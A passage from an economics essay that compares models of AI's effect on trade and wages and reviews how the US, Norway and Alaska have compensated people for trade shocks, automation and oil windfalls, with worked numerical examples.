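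Competition between suppliers would limit the increase. If another supplier offers the same service for $4.50, including the cost of switching, the price can't go above $4.50 even if no local accountants remain. Open models that anyone can run would have a similar effect. A supplier's market share is therefore weak evidence of its power over prices if customers can switch easily.

### Cheaper imports in the OECD's model

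*AI Meets Trade*, an OECD study by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), projects gains from AI for every country it covers. In its central estimates, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person over ten years. Mexico's gain is among the smallest, at roughly 0.03 to 0.2 points a year, depending on how quickly firms adopt AI and how much it can do.

The first step is to calculate each industry's productivity gain by multiplying three numbers: a 30% gain on tasks where AI helps, the share of the industry's tasks where it helps, and the rise in the share of firms using AI. If AI helps with 40% of tasks and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, productivity rises by 4.8% over the decade. If adoption rises by only 5 points, productivity rises by 0.6%. Filippucci and colleagues expect only 2% to 10% of firms in Mexico and Colombia to use AI in their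 core business by 2034, compared with 30% to 60% in the leading countries.

A model of trade between 76 countries then takes these gains as inputs. When American firms become more productive, their prices fall, and Mexicans can buy more with the same income. These savings make up half or more of the total gain in some Latin American countries. But competitors' lower prices also take sales from Mexican exporters, which offsets part of the benefit.

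Filippucci and colleagues reran the model with one country at a time using no AI, to estimate how much a country would gain from cheaper imports alone. The median OECD country gained only about 0.03 percentage points a year, or roughly 0.3% after a decade. Slow adopters therefore benefit only slightly from other countries' AI.

Mexico could gain more if its firms learned from their American suppliers how to use AI. The additional gain is modest if this learning effect is as strong as in research on patents. Filippucci and colleagues also tried an effect about six times stronger, chosen so that Latin America would keep pace with the slower European countries, and found that it tripled Mexico's gain.

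The Mexican figures are uncertain. Mexico had no comparable survey of AI use, so Filippucci and colleagues predicted its current adoption from its digital infrastructure, skills and innovation. Their list of tasks that AI can help with is based on what language models could do in 2023, alone or with extra software, and AI agents can now do much more. The gains could therefore be much larger than they estimate, but the payments to foreign suppliers, which they leave out, could be much larger too.

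### Why the conclusions differ

The OECD's model includes no payments for AI. It treats AI as a rise in the productivity of a country's own workers and capital, which Filippucci and colleagues say is reasonable as long as competition between AI companies passes the gains on to users. This is like setting μT and μN to zero in Levy Yeyati's formula. AI in local services would then leave spending unchanged for a given level of exports, and residents would benefit from cheaper services.

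The OECD's model also assumes that everyone who loses a job to AI finds another, as standard trade models do. The loss of production that Levy Yeyati describes depends on some people staying out of work. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, all displaced workers find jobs, but national welfare can still fall because a supplier has the power to set high fees and firms adopt AI without considering its effect on wages or the money that leaves the country.

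Only the OECD's model includes the effects of rising productivity in the rest of the world. In Levy Yeyati's model, agents can become cheaper, but cars, machines and other imports cannot. Mexico could both gain from cheaper American goods and lose from paying for American agents, and neither model combines the two effects. If agents spread through local services at a high price, the gain from cheaper imports looks too small to offset the loss. In the Brazilian illustration, agents at half the local cost reduced consumption by 2.1%, about seven times what the median OECD country gained over a decade from other countries' AI alone.

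The models also lead to different advice. Filippucci and colleagues want countries to adopt AI widely, because those that don't will lose export markets. Levy Yeyati's results support adoption by exporters, but suggest that a government should check prices before it subsidises foreign AI agents in accounting firms or its own offices. All three studies support having a choice of suppliers. The most useful new evidence for Brazil and Mexico would be invoices showing how much each industry pays foreign suppliers for a finished task, and figures for what local workers would charge for the same work.

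## The United States: compensating workers displaced by imports and robots

For sixty years, Americans who lost their jobs to imports could apply to a federal programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for retraining and longer unemployment benefits. It reached a small share of them, and Congress let it lapse in 2022. By then, Chinese imports had lowered prices for shoppers across the country, while the job losses fell mostly on places that made goods such as furniture, clothes and toys.

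### Could pay and did pay

In standard trade models, the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks turned this into a test for policy in 1939. A change passes if the winners could pay the losers in full and still be better off.

Suppose cheaper imports save each of 100 million households $200 a year, or $20 billion in total, and cost 500,000 workers $20,000 a year each, or $10 billion in total. If each household paid $100 a year to compensate the workers, the workers would lose nothing and each household would still be $100 ahead. The change passes the compensation test because the households could pay this, whether or not they do. Without that payment, each worker is $20,000 a year poorer.

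Defenders of the test say that a country makes many such changes, so someone who loses from one will gain from the next. That argument is reasonable if the losses fall on different people each time, but less reasonable for factory workers without a degree, who faced both Chinese imports and industrial robots in the same decades.

Actually paying compensation is also hard, because the government would need to know what each person would have earned without the change, which nobody can observe. A worker whose factory closes has reason to blame imports whatever the real cause, and a household that has to pay according to its gains has reason to understate them.

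### Dixit and Norman's taxes

Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman showed in *Theory of International Trade* (1980) that a government could in principle compensate everyone who lost from trade without knowing who they were. It would tax or subsidise goods and the earnings of each kind of labour and capital, so that households faced the same prices, wages and returns on capital as before trade opened. Firms would buy and sell at world prices.

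Suppose a country makes and consumes 60 machines and 60 bolts of cloth, each priced at $1, so households earn and spend $120. When trade opens, the world price is $1.50 for a machine and $1 for a bolt of cloth. With the same workers and capital, firms switch to making 90 machines and 20 bolts of cloth, together worth $155.

- Firms now pay out $155 to labour and capital. The government taxes the earnings that have risen and tops up those that have fallen until households again receive $120. That leaves it with $35.
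- Households would have to pay $1.50 for a machine, so the government pays 50 cents towards each of the 60 they buy. That costs $30.
- Households are exactly where they started, and the government has $5 left. It can use the money to cut the price of something that everybody buys, which makes everybody better off.

The remainder can't be negative. It equals the value of what firms now make minus the value of what households consume, both at world prices:

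revenue = p·x − p·c ≥ 0

Here p is the list of world prices, x is what firms now produce and c is what households consumed before trade. Firms could have kept producing c with the same workers and capital. They chose x instead, so x must be worth at least as much as c at prices p.

The government does not need a list of losers to run the scheme, but it has to set a separate tax for every kind of work and know what each kind would have paid without trade, which becomes guesswork after a few years. Collecting the taxes also costs money, and the whole gain in this example is only $5.

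A deeper objection is that compensation can remove workers' reason to change industries. The firms made more machines only because some workers left cloth for machines. If the government holds pay in both industries at its old level, and changing jobs costs a worker $1,000 in lost wages and a new lease, nobody has a reason to move. Robert Feenstra and Tracy Lewis pointed this out in 1994 and proposed adding payments for workers who move, which is roughly what Trade Adjustment Assistance was meant to provide.

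Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, work out a simpler version for AI. In their model, pay falls for workers whom AI can replace, such as translators, and rises faster than GDP for those who build it. The government taxes the builders and pays the translators. The required tax depends on what it is trying to protect, as in this made-up example with one builder for each translator:

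| | Before AI | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's wage | 100 | 115 | 200 |
| Translator's wage | 50 | 40 | 35 |
| Tax on the builder that keeps the translator at 50 | 0% | 8.7% | 7.5% |
| Tax on the builder that keeps the translator's third of their joint income | 0% | 10.1% | 21.7% |

The first tax rises and then falls, because the builder's pay eventually grows much faster than the translator's loss, while the second keeps rising. Neither tax reduces output in the model, but only because everyone works the same amount whatever the tax rate and the government can tell a builder from a translator. A real tax office sees people's incomes but can't easily tell who is a translator, and many people would claim to be one if they received money for it.

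### Chinese imports and local jobs

Chinese goods rose from 0.6% of American spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007. Over the same period, the share of working-age Americans with factory jobs fell from 12.6% to 8.4%. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated how much of this fall the imports caused.

Autor and colleagues compared commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. A zone that made toys in 1990 faced far more Chinese competition than one that made aircraft, even if both had the same number of factory workers. But imports can also rise because Americans are buying more, as when a housing boom increases both imports of Chinese furniture and jobs at American furniture makers. That would hide the jobs lost to Chinese competition. The researchers therefore used only the part of import growth that they could predict from China's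 sales to other rich countries, much as Giuntella and colleagues used data on robot adoption in Europe to study Chinese workers.

They then compared a zone more exposed than three-quarters of the others with one less exposed than three-quarters of them, between 2000 and 2007:

| | Difference in the more exposed zone |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing employees | −4.5% |
| Share of working-age people with a job | −0.8 percentage points |
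| Average weekly earnings | −0.8% |
| Unemployment, disability and income-assistance payments per person | about +2% to +3.5% |

Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the decline in American factory jobs. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* puts the loss at 1.5 to 2 million jobs between 2000 and 2007. The national figure is less certain than the local estimates because comparing places misses effects common to all of them.

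Some compensation came through federal disability benefits. In the exposed zones, these payments rose by more than thirty times as many dollars per person as Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme designed for the purpose. Most people who go on disability benefit stay on it until they retire or die, so this is an expensive way to help someone who might have worked again.

### Places recovered before workers did

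The growth of Chinese competition levelled off in 2010, according to *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021). *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tracks how towns and workers adjusted through the following decade, using records from 2000 to 2019 that link individual workers to their employers.

They calculated each zone's exposure to Chinese imports from its mix of industries, as Giuntella and colleagues did for Chinese cities' exposure to robots. They measured the growth in imports relative to the American market. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation more exposure. Jobs are expressed as a percentage of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

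| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people with a job, in percentage points | −1.4 | slightly worse than −1 |

The manufacturing loss by 2019 amounted to one factory job in seven and was still growing. But exposed places more than replaced those jobs after 2010. More than half of the gains were in health care and education, and many of the rest were in supermarkets and restaurants. These industries pay less than manufacturing for similar workers.

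The number of jobs rose, but the share of people with jobs fell because the population grew faster. In a zone where 700 of 1,000 adults work, adding 21 jobs and 50 adults would lower the share with jobs from 70% to 68.7% (721 of 1,050). Autor and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation more exposure raised the working-age population by about 5% by 2019, or 3% if they allow for earlier trends in each age group.

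Former factory workers became less likely to take a job in another zone, although most economists had expected people to leave. The new jobs went largely to people who had been children in 2000 or came from abroad. Women, graduates and Hispanic Americans took a larger share of the new jobs than they had of the factory jobs.

For every 1,000 people who worked in a factory in 2000 and were still of working age in 2019, one standard deviation more exposure meant:

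- 12 fewer in a local factory
- 16 fewer working in another zone
- 25 more in a local job outside manufacturing

That leaves 3 fewer at work, compared with nearly 10 fewer in 2010. Estimates by Autor and colleagues show that most of the fall in employment had been reversed by 2019, although they describe it as permanent. The damage to pay lasted longer. Workers who started in the bottom or middle third of earners became much less likely to reach the top third, and some in the middle dropped to the bottom. This happened even to middle earners who kept their factory jobs.

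Most of the long-run decline in factory employment came from young people who never took factory jobs, particularly US-born white men without a degree. This makes compensation even harder, because someone who would have gone to work at the furniture plant in 2008 but took a supermarket job instead has lost something, yet has no layoff to report on a claim form.

Autor and colleagues suggest that federal money for the elderly allows a town that sells less to the rest of the country to support more shops and clinics. Former factory workers stay, retire and become eligible for Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health insurance programmes, and the nurses who look after them have children who need teachers. The researchers haven't tested this explanation. If they are right, the effect resembles the spending side of the 100-worker economy, except that the money comes from Washington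 instead of an export boom.

### Did service jobs make up for the losses?

The main dispute about Chinese imports is whether job gains outside manufacturing offset factory job losses before 2008. Autor and colleagues found no gain in services large enough to do so. *The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method with confidential census records of individual workplaces and found that service jobs did offset the losses on average.

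About 40% of the factory job losses they attribute to China happened at workplaces that stayed open but changed what they did. Suppose a company designs and makes phones at a site with 100 employees. It moves production to China, lays off 40 people and keeps 60 designers and managers. Statisticians then reclassify the site from manufacturing to services, so manufacturing loses 100 jobs and services gain 60, even though those 60 people kept the jobs they had.

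Bloom and colleagues trace the disagreement to three choices. They use a newer industry classification, measure imports relative to the size of the American market rather than the number of workers, and start in 1997 instead of 2000. They don't claim that any of these is the only right choice. A result that depends on them is fairly weak evidence either way, and it describes the average place.

Some places also did worse than the average suggests. In zones with many graduates, including large cities and much of the West Coast, gains in service jobs clearly exceeded losses in factory jobs, but in much of the South and Midwest they barely covered them. A firm that closes a plant in North Carolina and then expands its head office in California replaces the jobs without helping the people who lost them. Both groups find that the new jobs mostly went to other people or other places, so they disagree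 less on this point than their headline results suggest.

### Robots

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo applied nearly the same method to robots instead of imports in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers reduced wages by 0.77% and the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points, compared with zones with no exposure.

The national effect is smaller than the local one, because robots make goods cheaper for buyers in other commuting zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that, nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. American factories added about that many robots in this period, and there were about 200 million working-age adults, so robots eliminated roughly 400,000 jobs, at most about a quarter of the number lost to Chinese imports.

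The 400,000 figure is rough for at least two reasons. The step from the local estimate to the national one depends on a model of trade between zones. The car industry also had far more robots than any other, so places around Detroit, which had other troubles, strongly influence the estimates. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo got similar results when they treated cars separately.

Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that robots reduced factory jobs in Germany too, but that new service jobs made up for them. Many of the factory workers stayed with the same employer in a different role. The number of jobs lost may depend on a country's institutions as well as its robots. German firms have stronger works councils and train more apprentices than American firms, so the same machine may do more harm in the United States.

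### Sixty years of Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance began in 1962, partly to maintain support for lower trade barriers. Workers at a plant, or someone acting for them, had to petition the Department of Labor, and an investigator decided whether imports or a move abroad had caused the layoffs. If so, everyone laid off from the plant during the period the decision covered could get retraining and up to three years of unemployment benefits, as long as they stayed in training.

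The programme was small because few people got in, not because it gave them little. Even after reforms in 2002, it helped fewer than 75,000 new workers a year and rejected more than 40% of petitions, according to Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*. Chinese imports alone were eliminating more than 200,000 factory jobs a year at the time. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) reports that the programme spent $441 million on 21,286 people in 2021, or almost $21,000 each.

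Investigators had to separate the effects of imports from those of new machinery, although the two often arrive at the same plant in the same year. A worker replaced by a robot got nothing under this programme, while one who lost the same job to a Chinese factory could get three years of support, a difference that is hard to justify.

The decision was difficult enough that some investigators approved more petitions than others, and which investigator a plant got was close to chance. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) uses this to estimate how approval affects earnings. For example, a lenient investigator might approve 70 petitions in 100 and a strict one 50. If the workers in the lenient investigator's cases, approved or not, later earn $10,000 more on average, the extra 20 approvals must account for the whole difference, because the two groups are otherwise alike.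 That comes to $50,000 for each additional worker approved.

Hyman found an effect of about that size. Among 300,000 workers, those who got help because of a lenient investigator earned around $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up roughly $10,000 while they trained. The yearly gain disappeared by the tenth year. Workers gained $2.70 for each dollar the programme cost the government, net of savings and extra tax revenue, which is a better return than most adult training. But the method measures the effect on borderline cases, and workers with an obvious claim may have gained more or less.

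Since the programme lapsed, workers who lose jobs to imports have had to rely mostly on ordinary unemployment insurance, which usually lasts 26 weeks. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment, which suggests that many people who lose work don't receive even these benefits.

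### Paying people to take a lower wage

The programme offered workers aged 50 or over an alternative, wage insurance, which required no training. If a worker who had earned $50,000 took a job at $40,000, the government paid half the difference, $5,000 a year, for up to two years. Total payments could not exceed $10,000, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000.

The subsidy rewards people for going back to work, whereas unemployment benefits stop when they do. But someone who receives it may rush into a bad job and still be in it when the payments end.

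Hyman and colleagues compared people just above and just below 50, using records of 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. Disability benefit also becomes easier to get at 50, which reduces employment and would hide part of the effect of wage insurance. They therefore made the same comparison among workers whose petitions had failed, who could get disability benefit but not wage insurance, and subtracted the result. For example, if employment jumped by 8 percentage points at age 50 in the first group and dropped by 4 in the second, the effect of wage insurance would be 12 points.

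Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference faded to zero after four years. Not counting the subsidy, they earned over $18,000 more over those four years than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. These estimates come from plants where workers were likely to know about the programme, and the effects were smaller where workers were less likely to know about it.

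Nearly all the gain came from finding work about three months sooner. The new jobs paid no less than those of workers without insurance, even though the subsidy should make people less choosy. Hyman and colleagues explain that employers offer less to people who have been out of work for longer, so a worker who accepts a slightly worse offer in April may do as well as one who holds out until July.

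The insurance also paid for itself. Under the study's central assumptions, it cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration, and gained the government $10,818 through extra tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. The second figure may be too high, because the calculation counts a full benefit for every month of work gained, and some people's benefits would have run out. But the extra tax revenue makes up nearly half of the gain, enough to cover the cost alone.

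Wage insurance might work less well if everyone could get it. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible, so they hardly affected other job seekers' chances. If half the job seekers in a town had the subsidy, some would get jobs that others would have taken, and employers might offer lower wages. Smaller schemes in Canada and Germany had modest or unclear effects, though both had rules that excluded people, such as a 26-week deadline for finding a full-time job.

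It didn't get people to move or change industries either, though many of its supporters had hoped it would. It may still do so for younger workers, who have longer to benefit from a new occupation.

### Taxing robots

A government can also act on the cause of the losses by taxing robots. The tax makes robots more expensive, so firms buy fewer and keep more workers, which supports the pay of people whom robots could replace. It helps these workers specifically, whereas an income tax treats a welder and a clerk who both earn $45,000 the same. The drawback is that firms give up some robots that would have made the country richer.

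Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), concluded that a tax on robots should be temporary. In their model, the tax helps older workers in routine jobs, who can't retrain, while young people can still choose another occupation. Once the older workers have retired, the best tax is zero, because a permanent one would encourage people to go into jobs that machines do better.

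In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculated how high such a tax should be by combining existing American estimates of how robots and Chinese imports affect pay at different incomes. They put the best tax at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's price and 0.03% to 0.11% of the value of Chinese imports.

The best tax rates are low because they depend on how much one more robot would widen the gap in pay, not how much all the robots so far have widened it, and because income tax already does some of the redistribution. The best rate may even fall as automation spreads and inequality grows, if each additional robot affects pay less than the last. Both studies imply that a government should mostly let firms buy the machines and compensate workers in other ways.

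### Why a profit tax leaves automation alone

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues for a much larger tax on automation, for a different reason. In its model, laid-off workers buy less, which reduces sales for every firm in the industry.

Suppose ten firms share a market. Replacing one worker saves a firm $30 and reduces the industry's sales by $40, but the firm bears only $4 of that loss. It gains $26, so it automates, and the other nine do the same. For each worker they replace, the firms together save $30 and lose $40. All of them would be richer if they all held back, but each does better by automating, whatever the others do. A tax of $36 per worker replaced would make each firm bear the full $40 loss.

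With Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative numbers, the right tax in a market with many firms is 35% of the replaced worker's wage, which is more than the AI itself costs. Costinot and Werning's tax is only a few per cent, but it is based on estimates of how robots affected pay, while nobody has measured the lost sales that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe. Their basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry.

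A tax on profits would not stop the firms from automating. If α is the share of work that a firm automates, π(α) is its profit and t is the tax rate, the firm chooses α to make (1 − t)π(α) as large as possible, and:

(1 − t)π′(α) = 0 exactly when π′(α) = 0

The tax drops out. If automating a task adds $10 to profit, a 40% tax leaves $6, which is still worth having. If it loses $10, the firm loses $6 and still won't do it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that an equal payment to every resident makes no difference to the choice either. The result needs several assumptions:

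- The rate is below 100% and the same for all profit.
- The firm can deduct every cost in full and at once, including the AI and the work of installing it.
- The firm can't avoid the tax by moving its profits or itself.
- The number of firms stays the same.
- The government doesn't direct the revenue to laid-off workers, since that would restore some of the lost sales.

Actual company taxes do not meet the second condition. If a firm deducts wages this year but has to spread the cost of a machine over ten years, the tax makes machines less attractive. If it can deduct the full cost of the machine at once, as well as the interest on the loan that paid for it, the tax can favour machines.

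Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat the result as a failure of the profit tax because they want to slow automation. For a government that mainly wants money for compensation, the same result is an advantage. Their argument for slowing automation also applies less to exporters. A chipmaker that sells to foreign data centres loses no sales when it lays off people at home, because they were never its customers.

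Profits also make up more of the income available to tax as labour's share declines. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, 2026), and 2026 is likely to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which they fall below half. This measure leaves out the self-employed, so it isn't comparable with the 58.4% that Autor and Kausik give for 2019. The lower share doesn't mean that pay has fallen, but unemployment insurance depends on contributions from wages, which now make up a smaller part of the economy.

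However, the money may not be available when workers first need it. Jackson and Kanik find that if one company controls AI, its profits are at first too small to make up for displaced workers' lost pay, so the government also has to tax the better-paid workers. By the time the profits are large enough, the company may have moved them abroad, as American companies did by transferring patents to Ireland.

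## Norway and Alaska: sharing oil income

Oil income is easier to tax than most of the profits in the earlier cases because a company can't move an oilfield to a country with lower taxes, as it can its patents or head office. Norway taxes oil and gas profits at 78%, invests the money abroad and spends the expected return on public services. Alaska saves part of the royalties that companies pay for the oil and minerals they extract, and gives every resident a cash dividend each year.

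Oil and gas will provide 22% of Norway's value added and 47% of its exports in 2026, according to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Backdrop*. Their share of jobs is much smaller. Statistics Norway linked 161,900 jobs to oil and gas extraction in 2023, most of them at suppliers. That was 5.5% of employment in mainland Norway (the economy excluding offshore petroleum and ocean shipping). The directorate counts more than 210,000 people directly or indirectly connected to the industry, or about 7%.

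Many of these jobs depend on new projects, as they did in Australia. The Norwegian government's *Revised national budget 2026* forecasts that investment will decline in the coming years because companies are finishing large projects without starting similar ones. Companies have already extracted more than half of the oil and gas that the directorate expects Norway to produce.

### Why companies still drill

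Suppose a barrel of oil costs $30 to find and produce, including a normal return for the company, and sells for $90. The remaining $60 is economic rent. A government can take most of that $60 and the company will still want to produce the barrel. But if the government took 78% of the $90, the company would have less than $20 to cover $30 of costs and would leave the oil in the ground.

Norway taxes oil companies on their profits rather than their sales. They pay the ordinary company tax of 22%, then a special tax of 71.8% on the remainder. The aim is that projects worth doing for the country should also be worth doing for the company, according to *Fundamental regulatory principles* on Norwegian Petroleum, an official information site.

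Whether that works depends on when companies can deduct their costs. Suppose a project costs 100 now and will bring in income worth 150 in today's money. If the company has to spread the deduction over many years, the 100 it deducts may be worth only 60 today.

| | No tax | 78% tax, cost deducted at once | 78% tax, cost deducted over many years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Cost | 100 | 100 | 100 |
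| Value of the deduction | – | 100 | 60 |
| Tax | 0 | 39 | 70.2 |
| Left for the company | 50 | 11 | −20.2 |

If a project costs 100 and brings in 150, a 78% tax with an immediate deduction means that the government in effect pays 78 of the cost and receives 117 of the income. The company pays 22 and receives 33, so it still earns 50% on its own money, as it would without the tax. With a slow deduction, the same tax rate can turn a good project into a loss.

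Since 2022, companies have been able to deduct investment immediately when calculating the special tax, as Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system* explains. They can also deduct exploration costs and losses on one field from income on others. The system comes close to the full and immediate deduction that, in the American case, would keep a profit tax from changing firms' choices. It falls slightly short because the deduction under the ordinary company tax is still spread over several years. A company that invests 100 kroner saves 71.8 kroner in special tax immediately and about 6 more over the following years.

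The state is also an owner. At the end of 2024 it had direct stakes in 44 producing fields, where it pays its share of the costs and receives its share of the income. If it owns 30% of a field that makes a profit of 100, it receives 30 as an owner and 54.6 in tax on the other 70. It also owns 67% of Equinor, a listed oil company. Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* estimates that the state received NOK 656 billion from oil and gas in 2025, of which 42% came from direct stakes and Equinor dividends. The first forecast for 2026 was NOK 521 billion. AOG Digital's *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26* reports that the government later raised it by 30% because it expected oil to average $91 a barrel instead of $67.

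### From 100 kroner to 2.34 a year

Norway's government puts its oil income into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests abroad. Under the spending rule, the government takes out only what it expects the fund to earn above inflation, about 3% a year.

| What happens to 100 kroner of profit | Kroner |
|---|---|
| Ordinary company tax, 22% | 22 |
| Special tax, 71.8% of the remaining 78 | 56 |
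| Left for the company | 22 |
| Paid into the fund | 78 |
| Added to public spending each year, 3% of 78 | 2.34 |

If the fund earns what the government expects, Norway can spend 2.34 kroner in today's money every year without reducing the 78 kroner in the fund. After about 33 years, it will have spent 78 kroner in total.

The sums are large because Norway has been saving for decades. The 2026 budget proposal used NOK 579.4 billion of fund money, equal to 2.8% of the fund and 26.8% of budget spending, according to the Norwegian government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*. The fund was therefore worth about NOK 20,700 billion. If it lost a fifth of its value, 3% of it would be NOK 124 billion less, or almost 6% of the budget. Norway now depends less on the oil price and more on financial markets. The rule leaves some room to absorb such a loss. A former finance minister quoted by IPE, a pensions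 magazine, called 3% a "long-term benchmark" rather than a target for each year.

### Saving abroad to keep costs down

When a government spends oil money at home, it raises local costs and adds to the Dutch disease seen in the Australian case. If it buys foreign shares and bonds instead, it adds nothing to demand at home.

In the 1,000-worker country from that case, residents spent half of a gain of 110 on services, which created demand for 55 more workers. If the government had taken 78% of the gain and saved it abroad, residents would have had 24 left and spent 12 of it on services. The government would have spent another 2.6 the next year. Together, this spending would have created demand for about 15 more workers instead of 55, and nearby factories would have lost fewer workers.

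However, the fund only postpones much of this demand. If the ore price stayed high for 20 years, the government would be spending about 51 a year from the fund. Adding the 12 that residents spend brings the total to about 63, compared with 55 in the version without a fund. Norway has reached this later stage. Its use of fund money in 2026 is equivalent to 12.6% of mainland GDP after adjusting for the business cycle, according to the Norwegian government's *The Revised National Budget*.

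### Nurses' pay and oil profits

Fund money goes into the general budget, so it helps pay for schools, hospitals and pensions that people use whether or not anyone in their family works in oil. Without it, Norway would need to raise taxes or cut services by about an eighth of mainland GDP. Spending the money on public services also creates jobs directly.

Wage bargaining also spreads some of the gain. In Norway, unions and employers in manufacturing industries that compete abroad settle first, and other industries treat the result as a norm. Suppose oil companies could afford a 10% pay rise and an aluminium smelter 4%. If each bargained alone, the oil companies would draw workers away from the smelter, and hospitals would have to pay more or lose nurses. If everyone follows a norm of 4%, the smelter keeps its workers and nurses get the same percentage rise as oil workers. The other 6% that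 the oil companies could have paid becomes profit, and the state collects 78% of it.

The norm applies only to pay rises, so it doesn't close the pay gap between an offshore engineer and a nurse, and companies can add local rises. But the norm reduces the advantage of happening to work in the industry whose product rose in price.

### When 3% is a lot of money

Norwegian politicians have long worried that spending too much oil money would overheat the economy. In 2025 three opposition parties called the government's revised budget too expansive, NewsInEnglish.no reports.

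The government used NOK 367.6 billion of fund money in 2023 and proposes to use NOK 608.4 billion in 2027, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). That is a 66% increase in four years, before allowing for inflation. Yet the 2.7% of the fund it planned to use in 2026 was within the rule. The rule limits spending relative to the fund, which is now more than four and a half times as large as mainland GDP, so 3% of the fund is about 14% of mainland GDP. When the stock market rises, the rule lets the government spend more even if the economy has no spare workers.

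The damage so far is hard to establish. Energy Connects' *Norway Struggles to Diversify Its Economy Hooked on Oil and Gas* cites a Harvard index of economic complexity on which Norway has fallen further behind other Nordic countries since the early 2000s, and says the strong krone will make it harder to develop other exports. But a large oil discovery makes a country's economy less varied even if the government saves all the revenue. Some of the extra money is also spent on weapons or aid bought abroad, which do little to raise Norwegian wages. The 2026 budget included NOK 85 billion in support for Ukraine, equal to about 15% of the fund money used.

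### Alaska's dividend

In the 1970s, oil from Alaska's North Slope brought the state a windfall of nearly $900 million, which legislators quickly spent. Voters responded in 1976 by amending the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which invests part of the royalties. It was worth $83 billion in September 2025, according to Fortune (2025). *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer, 2023) reports that since 1985 only 2% to 3% of the fund's yearly growth has come from oil revenue and the rest from reinvested earnings.

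Alaska added the dividend to its original plan for the fund. Governor Jay Hammond wanted residents to have a reason to protect the fund, and the state paid them $1,000 each in 1982. A formula then set the amount for more than thirty years. The state divided about a tenth of the fund's income from the previous five years equally among residents, including children, who had lived in Alaska for at least a year. If the fund earned $20 billion in five years, 600,000 people would share $2 billion and get about $3,300 each.

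Alaska has paid smaller dividends than its formula prescribes since 2016, and the legislature now decides the amount in budget negotiations, as Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024) explains. In 2025 the governor proposed about $3,900 and lawmakers approved $1,000, the smallest dividend in the state's history when adjusted for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The 2026 payment is $1,200, including $200 for energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Sabbatini reports in the Juneau Independent that lawmakers added the $200 because the Iran war had raised oil prices and the state's revenue. Budget negotiations have thus partly restored the link between the dividend and the oil price, which the old formula had largely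 removed.

A dividend of $3,900 would cost Alaska about $2.3 billion a year, compared with $0.6 billion for one of $1,000. The state also uses the fund's earnings to pay for public services, so a larger dividend leaves less for schools and roads. But paying $1,000 instead of $3,900 costs a family of four $11,600, whether it earns $40,000 or $400,000 a year. An income tax would raise the same money mostly from people with higher incomes, but Alaska repealed its income tax in 1980.

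The cuts matter most to poor families. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (2024) estimates that without the dividend, as many as 15% of Alaskan children would live in poor families instead of 10%. The effect has weakened since 2000 as inflation has reduced the dividend's value. The dividend was supposed to make voters care about the fund. The constitution protects the fund, but it hasn't stopped lawmakers from shrinking the dividend.

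### Building a second Alaska

People who receive money without working for it may decide to work less. To test whether Alaska's dividend has this effect, Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states, called a synthetic control. Comparing Alaskans with one another can't fully show whether it does, because nearly all of them receive the dividend and they all shop in the same local economy.

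Suppose 64% of adults in Alaska have jobs before the dividend, compared with 60% in one state and 70% in another. A weighted average of the two states, with weights of 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second, also gives 64%. If employment later rises to 62% in the first state and 71% in the second, the same average gives 65.6%, which is the estimate for Alaska without a dividend. Any difference between 65.6% and Alaska's actual employment rate is the estimated effect of the dividend.

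Jones and Marinescu chose their mix of states to resemble Alaska between 1977 and 1981 in employment, age, sex, education and industry. For the employment rate, the mix consisted of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. They then followed Alaska and the mix until 2014.

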